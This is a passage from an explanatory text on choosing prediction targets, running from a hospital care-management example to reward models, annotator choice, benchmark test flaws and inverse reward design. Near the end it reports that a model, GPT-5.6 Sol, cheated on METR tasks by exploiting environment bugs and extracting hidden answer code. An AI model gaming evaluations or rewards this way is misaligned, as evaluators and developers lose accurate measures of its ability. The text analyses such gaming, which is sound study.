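Face validity is the weakest of these. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it. Cost easily passes as a measure of sickness, because it is well known that sick people have higher medical bills. Discriminant validity is harder to establish. Coston and colleagues give the example of social intelligence measures, which correlate so highly with measures of mental alertness that they may not capture a separate ability.

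Suppose physicians read the charts of several hundred patients from last year and rate each patient's need. The next table shows invented averages for the patients with the highest rating.

| Candidate target | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 1 as a share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $30,000 | $21,000 | 70% |
| Active chronic conditions | 5.0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Emergency visits | 2.0 | 2.6 | 130% |

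Cost understates need in group 1, while emergency visits overstate it, perhaps because people without a doctor nearby go to the emergency room instead. Chronic conditions come closest to matching need. As in the earlier ten-patient example, a strong overall correlation with need could hide these differences, so the convergent test has to be run on each group separately.

The physicians also make mistakes. If patients in group 1 see doctors less often, their charts contain less information, and the physicians may underrate how sick they are. The group 1 patients with the highest rating would then be sicker than the group 0 patients with the same rating, and the real shortfall in their bills would be larger than $9,000.

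Physicians' ratings also vary at random. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which draws on the same framework, describes test-retest reliability, meaning that a repeated measurement should give a similar result. The hospital could ask its physicians to rate 50 charts again a month later. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.64 and the errors are random, even a perfect measure of need would have a correlation of only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with a single set, so a hospital that required 0.9 would reject every target it tried.

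Few teams can run all seven tests. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) proposes a measure of how far search results reinforce gender stereotypes and goes through the tests for it. It leaves out face validity as too subjective and leaves predictive validity open because testing it would require a user study.

### Drawing what causes the recorded outcome

The discriminant test works only if someone thinks to check distance, and a causal diagram helps with this. For cost, the hospital would draw an arrow from need to doctor's visits and another from visits to bills, then add whatever else affects visits or prices, such as distance, insurance and past enrolment in the programme. Every path to the target that doesn't start from need is a possible source of label bias. The diagram also helps with choosing input variables, because the theorem on leaving variables out depends on how each variable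 relates to the construct.

People with technical training may miss important causal links between design choices and harms. Black and colleagues describe a class in which students heard a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, then had to explain a harm in a field they chose. The team that chose child welfare noted that the risk tool recorded race only as White, Black or Other, and suggested that this might explain its harm to Black communities. Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for coarse categories to have that effect. Several other teams blamed biased data and proposed collecting more.

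In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose that the people affected by a system help draw the diagram. They trace the failure of the care-management algorithm to the causal assumption that sicker patients of every background spend more on care and that nothing else affects spending. Patients who had struggled to get care could have corrected this assumption. In community based system dynamics, residents or patients learn to build the diagrams themselves instead of only answering a modeller's questions.

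The simplest kind of diagram is a causal loop. A plus sign on an arrow means that two variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. At the hospital, more places for a group lead to more doctor's appointments (+), which raise its bills (+), which raise its scores (+), which bring it more places (+). This loop is reinforcing, so a group that starts with few places tends to keep getting few. Another loop runs through emergencies. More places lead to fewer emergencies (−), which lower the group's bills and scores, so this loop works against the first. The diagram doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show that this year's enrolments will change the records for next year's model.

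A stock-and-flow diagram adds quantities. A stock is something that accumulates, and flows fill or drain it. Suppose 20 people in each group develop diabetes every year. Doctors find half of the undiagnosed cases each year in group 0 but only a fifth in group 1. The stock of undiagnosed people grows until doctors find 20 a year, which happens at 40 people in group 0 and 100 in group 1. Chronic conditions, the candidate that did best in the chart review, would therefore keep understating illness in group 1 as long as the difference in diagnosis lasts.

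Martin and colleagues cite uses of the method in maternal health, food systems and mental health care, but they did not try it on a machine-learning project. They think that including African American community members would probably have prevented the choice of cost as the target. This is plausible because patients know poor access to care at first hand. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same problem to teams with and without community members and comparing the targets they choose. If community members disagree about the arrows, the hospital could analyse each account separately, as Okubo does for causal estimates.

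### Comparing who each candidate would select

The hospital can now train one model per target and look at the resulting lists of 41 patients. These figures are invented.

| Training target | Selected from group 0 | Selected from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 24 | 17 |
| Active chronic conditions | 20 | 21 |
| Emergency visits | 17 | 24 |

Suppose the first two lists have 29 patients in common. The choice between those targets then affects only 12 places, and physicians could read the charts of just the 24 patients who appear on one list but not the other, without knowing which list each came from. If they judged that 4 of the 12 patients picked only by cost had high need, and 9 of the 12 picked only by chronic conditions, this would favour chronic conditions as the target. The evidence would be modest, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Reading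 the charts from another year's lists would provide more evidence.

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown et al., 2024) is an interactive version of this comparison for people without technical training. The user imagines hiring staff and defines a "good" employee twice, each time setting sliders for how much five traits matter: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. For each definition, the software computes a weighted average of each person's cognitive test scores, using data from real people. It then draws 100 "good" employees from the top 15%, favouring the highest scorers, and trains a model on the labels. Charts compare the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects.

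Gala and colleagues report that changing the definition of a good employee often changes the demographics of the selected applicants a lot. The random draw of good employees could explain part of any difference. The paper is a demonstration and leaves user studies for later, so there is no evidence yet that people who try the simulator choose better targets afterward. The sliders also differ from common practice, in which employers identify current staff they consider good and developers train a model to find similar applicants.

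*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a comparison that needs no physicians. Its method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The network needs more records to do this well when the patients are more varied. AEquity trains the network on samples of increasing size, fits a curve to the error and uses the curve's second derivative to estimate a sample size for each group, expressed as a base-2 logarithm. If a target marks similar patients as high-risk in both groups, the two values should be close.

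The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients from the care-management data. When they defined high risk by total cost, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, meaning one group needed about 39% more records than the other. When they defined it by active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AEquity results therefore supported using chronic conditions, the target that had selected the most Black patients in the original study, and required only 3% of the data.

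However, a target that marks similar patients in both groups isn't necessarily valid. A target assigned by coin toss would pass this check if the two groups had similar records overall, and a perfect measure of need might fail it if they had different illnesses. The method can also lead a team to choose a target that doesn't answer its question. In a national health survey, the values for Black and White participants differed less for death within five years than for death within one year. Gulamali and colleagues therefore trained a model on five-year deaths, with extra records from Black participants. The gap between groups was smaller than in a model for one-year deaths, but a hospital planning the coming year may have little use for a five-year forecast.

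AEquity can also recommend which group to collect more data from. On chest X-rays, following its recommendations reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed but AUROC fell for both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients. All of these tests used existing data, so nobody knows yet how the method would affect patients.

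### How data scientists choose

Data scientists rarely follow a sequence like this one. Those whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed usually started from the data they had and revised the target until it seemed good enough. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, portability (whether other sites could use the same definition) and the resources required. When a target fell short, they used one of five strategies.

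| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Copies a formulation from a similar project | Predicting whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0, because earlier admissions projects had done so |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one target | Measuring "work ethic" as the gap between students' grades and the grades that their test scores predict |
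| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney function instead of heart disease as a complication of diabetes |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap outcome and checks it against a better one that few records contain | Using results from an early online lesson to measure reading ability, with test scores from a few schools as a check |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the target | Going through 20 to 30 rounds with clinicians to define an animal disease |

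Each strategy can improve or damage validity. The data scientist who changed the prediction target from heart disease to kidney function did so because heart disease was hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were going to be used in a clinic.

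Some evidence supported the composite measure of work ethic. Students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched who stayed in college and graduated. But a student with a night job or a long illness may also have worse grades than her test scores predict, so the measure needs a discriminant test. Composite targets can also be hard to explain. Another interviewee built a model that inferred students' engagement from several outcomes, and colleagues distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The interviewee found a single outcome easier to defend, even though it was less valid.

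Some interviewees tested validity, usually without using the word. One compared a disease's frequency in the diagnostic codes with its known prevalence. Another printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the scores. A third, asked about length of stay as a measure of illness, pointed out that a patient can spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited the fifteen interviewees through their own professional networks and relied mostly on the interviewees' accounts of past projects. The interviews therefore show which strategies exist and why people use them, but can't show how common they are. The researchers also noticed "standard erosion" in several projects, where people relaxed their standard of validity over successive revisions to get better performance or a simpler model.

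### An experiment with 55 targets

Guo and colleagues studied this drift in a controlled experiment with 48 university students who had some training in machine learning. Participants played a data scientist trying to find students with mental health problems during the Covid-19 pandemic and offer them therapy. In a second scenario, they looked for students whose academic performance had dropped. Each scenario offered the 55 targets mentioned earlier, built from ten yes-or-no survey answers. For mental health, these ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing.

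The software quickly trained a model on any target and showed its sensitivity (true positive rate). It also had a relevance score for each target. A language model converted the descriptions of the target and the goal into lists of numbers, and the score measured how similar the two lists were. Each participant used two of four interfaces, so 24 people used each one:

- Baseline gave no recommendations and no relevance scores.
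- Performance First ranked the targets by sensitivity.
- Relevance First ranked them by relevance and showed the scores.
- Pareto Front showed both measures and put first the targets that no other target beat on both.

The table shows effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means people using the first interface in the row chose targets with higher values. A dash means the paper gives no effect size.

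| Comparison | Relevance, by text similarity | Relevance, by human judgement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Front and Baseline | 1.16 | 0.75 | −0.84 |
| Relevance First and Baseline | 1.14 | – | – |
| Pareto Front and Performance First | 1.34 | 0.84 | −1.13 |
| Relevance First and Performance First | 1.33 | 0.78 | −0.84 |

People who saw relevance scores chose more relevant targets and gave up some sensitivity. If the values follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.16 means that a random Pareto Front user would choose a more relevant target than a random Baseline user about 79% of the time. Baseline users started with relevant targets and gradually moved to ones with higher sensitivity, apparently without noticing. With all four interfaces, participants described their final choice as moderately relevant and were similarly satisfied and confident.

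The first column of results probably overstates the benefit, because relevance was measured with the same score that two of the interfaces displayed. Someone who trusted that score would do well on this measure even if the score was wrong. To check this, Guo and colleagues used judgements that participants had made before choosing a target, about which target was more relevant in each of 30 random pairs. A statistical model turned these judgements into a second relevance score. With this score, the effects were more than a third smaller, and the difference between Pareto Front and Baseline was only weakly significant (p = 0.066). The evidence that showing relevance is better than ranking targets by performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than giving no recommendations.

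All four interfaces gave fast feedback, so the experiment can't show that speed caused the drift. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who had to wait longer for each result would stay closer to the relevant targets, but testing this would require a slower version of the software.

The study's setup also made drift more likely. The researchers chose survey answers for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted. They struggled to find a second such set, so for the academic performance task they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant names to the answers that were hardest to predict. Sensitivity ignores false alarms, so it can make a poor target look good. The participants were students who had at most 15 minutes per task. Experienced staff might not be swayed by a high score for hand-washing, although the interviews suggest that professionals also give up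 some validity for performance.

Recommendations also had drawbacks. Eighteen participants felt that the rankings or scores had biased their choice. Pareto Front users looked at an average of 8.5 different targets, compared with 14.8 for Baseline users. One participant who used Performance First found his final choice on the fifth page of the list and said he would have missed it if he had been less patient.

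### Fixing the evaluation and checking it later

Both studies suggest that people lower their standards after they see results. The strictest remedy is pre-registration, in which a team commits to its whole formulation before training a model. Guerdan and colleagues think this would stop data scientists from learning what their data can support. They propose instead that teams set minimum standards for each criterion in advance, then revise the target as often as they like.

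The hospital could write down three standards before training anything:

- Among patients whom physicians rate as equally needy, the average value of the target differs between groups by no more than 10%.
- At least 60% of the places go to patients whom physicians rate as having high need.
- The true positive rates of the two groups, measured against the physicians' ratings, differ by no more than 0.10, with at least 100 high-need patients per group in the test records.

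Cost and emergency visits fail the first standard in the chart review, however well a model predicts them, and chronic conditions narrowly pass. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a patient group might want stricter ones, but nobody chose them to suit a particular model. If no target passes, the team has already agreed on a reason to stop. If one does, the hospital can run a multiverse analysis over the remaining choices to see whether the result holds.

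After deployment, the programme changes the outcomes of the patients in it, so the hospital can't just compare those outcomes with the predictions. It could give 31 places to the patients with the highest scores and assign the last 10 by lottery among the next 20. After five years, it would have about 50 patients who won a place and 50 similar patients who didn't. Comparing the two groups would show how much the programme helps patients near the cutoff, and the second group would show what happens to such patients without it.

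The hospital should also record how its staff respond to the scores. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. Seeing a risk estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Physicians might also follow a score for some patients and overrule it for others, so the hospital could log each time a score is overruled and compare patient groups.

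A slow check may finish after the model has already changed. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lender Upstart that began with a 2020 legal agreement between the company, the civil rights organisation NAACP and a law firm. The investigators found a gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants, then tested different sets of input variables to find a less discriminatory model. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had updated its own model before they finished. A hospital that updates its model every year therefore needs a check that takes well under a year.

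### Validity as a number

Some researchers would object to the 10% standard and to relevance scores in general. Validity draws on several kinds of evidence, and a single number can hide a serious failure. If the hospital scored each of the seven kinds from 0 to 10 and averaged them, a target such as cost could score 2 for discriminant validity and 9 for each of the other six, and still average 8.

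The relevance score in Guo and colleagues' experiment compares wording and doesn't use the data. It would give "medical costs" the same score whether or not bills understated one group's needs. A team could also raise a text-similarity score by rewording the description of its target. AEquity has the opposite weakness, because it compares patients' records without accounting for what the target means.

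Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They told participants to rely on their own judgement, and they present the score as a guardrail. People don't agree perfectly on relevance either. Agreement between pairs of human judges was 0.45 for mental health and 0.49 for academic performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges' agreement with the score was similar for mental health, at 0.44, and higher for academic performance, at 0.64.

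Scoring validity numerically helps in practice because a team that sees an AUROC for every target and nothing about validity will probably choose by AUROC. Setting a separate minimum for each test avoids the worst effects of averaging, because a high score on one test can't make up for failing another. A low relevance score is a good reason to reconsider a target, but a high one is weak evidence, like face validity, and doesn't replace the chart review.

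### When not to predict

Sometimes no target is good enough. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. An early version predicted test results accurately. The data scientist then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick, while the clinic would use the model on everyone. The team considered several workarounds, but none was feasible, so they dropped the project. The data scientist later learned about case-control methods from biostatistics, which would have suited the problem. Stopping was reasonable given what the team knew, but asking a biostatistician first might have saved the project.

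Other goals are poorly suited to prediction even with excellent data. Deciding who should receive an organ is partly a question of fairness between people who have waited a long time and people who would live longest with the organ. Records of past transplants can't settle that question. A hospital can predict how long each patient would survive after a transplant, but people have to decide how much survival should count against waiting time.

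A model that ranks patients for a programme also can't show whether something else would help them more. If patients in group 1 are sicker because they can't get to a clinic, a bus service might help them more than a better ranking for the programme's 41 places. The causal diagrams that Martin and colleagues recommend could reveal this, because they show what keeps people from getting care as well as who needs it. Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness and found that it concentrates on the modelling stage, and that the earlier question of whether a model is viable at all has been little studied.

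Even without a model, someone still has to pick 41 patients, and in the care-management study doctors' judgement corrected only a small part of the gap between Black and White patients. A simple rule, such as ranking people by their current number of chronic conditions, also has faults. For example, it misses undiagnosed illness. But patients can understand the rule and point out when it is wrong.

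The hospital can compare the simple rule with the best model on last year's patients. Suppose the rule would have given 27 of the 41 places to people whom physicians rated as having high need, and the model 29. The hospital would then have to decide whether reaching two more of these patients a year justifies the model's cost and the difficulty of explaining its decisions.

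## Objectives learned from human preferences and automated graders

The hospital could choose its target from columns it already had. A company training a chatbot has to create its target, because nobody routinely records whether an answer was good. It usually pays people to compare answers or writes a program that grades them, then trains the chatbot to get higher scores.

This last step makes errors in the target more harmful. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that only exploit an error in it, whereas patients don't rewrite their medical records to get into a care programme.

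### How a reward model works

A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on human comparisons:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives each answer a score, r.
4. A formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the annotator prefers the first answer.
5. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable.
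6. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

The formula in step 4 is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports players from match results:

Pr(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn, and the reward model scores the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.2. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. The loss is −log(0.69) = 0.37 if she picks the first answer and 1.17 if she picks the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability given to the answer she didn't pick, so it is more than twice as large if she picks the second answer (0.69) as if she picks the first (0.31).

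Adding 5 to both answers' scores would leave the probability unchanged. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains, a reward model learns to rank two options and doesn't learn what makes an answer good in an absolute sense. A score difference of 0.8 means that about 69 of 100 annotators would prefer the first answer, but it doesn't show whether they thought it slightly or far better.

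The parts of the formulation are the same as at the hospital.

| Part | Hospital | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Need for care | A good answer |
| Target | Next year's bills | The answer an annotator picked |
| Input variables | Diagnoses, medications, past bills | The text of the prompt and answer, including length, layout and style |
| Records | Past patients | The prompts, the pairs of answers and the annotators |

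Inputs such as answer length can distort a reward model's scores. A hurried annotator may pick the longer answer because it looks thorough. If a reward model has learned to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.3 points for every 100 words, a correct answer of 100 words gets 1.3 points and a wrong one of 500 words gets 1.5. A language model trained on this score gains about as much from 333 extra words as from being right. The developer can't leave out length as she could the policing variable in the arrest example, because length is part of the text.

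### What an annotator's choice stands for

"A good answer" is a vague construct, and companies can interpret an annotator's choice in several ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, so a company should hire people likely to reproduce the designers' judgements. It can ask them which answer best fits company policy and test them against an answer key. On the evidence model, annotators' choices are evidence about something else, such as medical facts, so the company should hire people who know the subject. On the authority model, annotators have a right to a say of their own, so testing them against an answer key makes no sense.

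For the question about burns, these readings would favour trained contractors, nurses and ordinary users respectively. The three groups might well pick different answers.

The readings also differ on what to do when annotators disagree. Under the extension model, a company can treat disagreement as noise and record only the majority's choice. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer. If the company trains on all 100 votes, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is log(60/40), about 0.41. If it records a single win for the first answer, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, because the data for this comparison omit the 40 votes for the other answer.

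### Changing the annotators

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much the choice of annotators matters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer for the same quality gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases.

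Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. (These figures come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.)

The team then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

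| Groups compared | Quality measured | Advantage of the first group's models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 percentage points |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 percentage points |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.4 percentage points |

Whether these gaps are improvements depends partly on who is judging. Black participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so they may have seen less to correct. Agreement within each group was also low (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so no group had a single view that a model could learn.

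How the team processed the ratings also had large effects. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Both gains may come partly from having more data. The 5,475 toxicity ratings cover 1,761 answers, so taking a majority vote leaves about a third as many records, and the yes-or-no version drops neutral ratings.

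Developers can also weight annotators unequally. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in a public dataset and gives less weight to those with low estimates. It rated most of them reliable and a sizeable minority less so. The weighting should help if these less reliable annotators were careless, but it would probably suppress their views if they were careful and had unusual preferences. Outsiders can seldom check which it is because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out, there is little information about who annotated most reward datasets.

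A more accurate language model annotator doesn't always produce a better result. *EditScore* (2025) trained two reward models for image editing on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and one with labels from GPT-5. GPT-5 was the more accurate annotator (0.755 against 0.705), but the image editor trained with the GPT-4.1 labels scored slightly higher, at 6.375 against 6.292 with GPT-4.1 as judge and 5.834 against 5.768 with GPT-5 as judge. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of the GPT-4.1 scores, which gave training a clearer signal. Both differences in the editor's scores are under 0.1 points, so repeating the training could plausibly reverse them.

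### Removing a few comparisons

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model one score instead of scoring each answer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove from such a ranking to change the winner. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change.

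| Dataset | Judge | Comparisons removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

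In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The scoring formula gives such upsets a large effect. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win would have pulled it up (0.95 against 0.05). Removing these two losses moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

These are worst cases, like the label errors that Meyer and colleagues studied. Two votes lost at random would almost never be these two. The result mainly shows that the top two models were too close to separate, and the basketball figures show that such near-ties also occur outside AI. But a company that picks a model because it ranks first is relying on such a small gap.

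Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so having a clearer winner could partly explain its stability. The experiment tested rankings, and its numbers don't apply to reward models, in which one comparison affects the scores of many answers. But reward models trained with the same formula still give extra weight to surprising choices, so having someone reread the most surprising ones before training could help.

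### Changing features that shouldn't matter

A reward model can also score two answers in a different order when only the wording or layout changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. It altered the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, or putting spaces around punctuation marks.

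The clearest case was RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct answer gave its result in a box and every wrong answer gave it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have scored 100% before the swap and 0% after, so these models were also using the content. The original test couldn't measure how much they depended on the box, because the box always marked the correct answer.

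The changes also affected which reward model was most accurate. Among the seven that output a score directly, the leader on the original test lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer could reasonably discount changes designed to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. But paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of a reward model that the team trained in the standard way by about 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt.

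The team reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the score that people gave answer y, and y′ is the paraphrase, the loss for each answer is

(r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(y′))²

On difficult chat prompts, this raised accuracy on the altered test from 54.1% to 57.7% but lowered accuracy on the original from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety prompts, accuracy fell on both versions. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a language model judged the new reward model's picks better in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so human judges would provide stronger evidence.

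Irrelevant features of the prompt can also affect a reward model's score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in a person's race or sex. Scores were about 0.24 higher when the prompt described the person as White or male. Whether this does harm depends on how a developer uses the score. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, so an extra 0.24 for every answer cancels out. If the developer instead kept every answer above a fixed cutoff, more answers to the prompts about White or male people would pass.

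Comparing answers within each prompt can't correct this constant, for the same reason that adding 5 to both scores changed nothing in the burn example. The study found a second bias, which does affect GRPO. The reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the race or sex in the prompt, so training would teach the language model to answer different groups differently.

### Tests that reject correct code

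For programming tasks, developers can replace annotators with automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model is given the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a change, which is checked with hidden tests. The construct is whether the change fixes the fault, and the target is whether the changed code passes the tests.

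OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In its summary, OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed account it attributes some of the faults to the problem descriptions.

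| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The audited problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found errors in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer who lacked it would score at most 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

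Some models had been exposed to the tasks or their solutions, which is a form of leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. The faulty tests made this exposure a bigger advantage, because a model that had seen the original fix could guess the required name, while an equally good programmer who hadn't would fail.

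OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit was well suited to finding tests that reject good code because it looked at problems that a model often failed. Finding tests that accept bad code would require reviewing solutions that passed. A developer who trains a model on automatic tests needs both reviews, since training would reward any bad code that the tests accept.

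### Three scores for one model

Even with sound tests, someone has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

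GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
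|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, tasks of this length would be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it.

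Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success measures skill at beating the test. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The standard method seems the most reasonable for estimating how much work the model can do without cheating, but METR considers none of the three figures robust.

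METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the choice of task description could also change the estimate.

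### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers can also write a reward themselves, as a formula. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that people write such formulas with certain situations in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay on dirt paths where it can. She tests it in places with dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which her formula doesn't mention, and drives into it.

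In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a formula if it produces behaviour she values in the places she had in mind. If w is the reward she intends and w̃ the one she writes,

Pr(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, according to the intended reward w, of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each intended reward is, given the reward she wrote. Since the training environment had no lava, every weight on lava fits the written reward equally well.

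Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes five steps, two of them through lava, and a detour takes nine. The robot treats −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely weights for each lava square.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's formula, taken literally | −5 | −9 |
| Average over the three weights | −5 | −9 |
| Worst of the three weights | −25 | −9 |

A robot that averages over its uncertainty still takes the direct route, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the formula literally, even when it had no lava sensor and only 50 numbers describing each square. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, which could mistake lava for the target.

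The method corrects for situations the designer didn't consider, but a cautious robot would also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the designer's mistakes are random. By contrast, a hospital that uses bills as its target makes a systematic mistake, and does so for patients already in its records. The experiments used simple grids and a simulated designer, so they don't show how well the method handles rewards that real people write.

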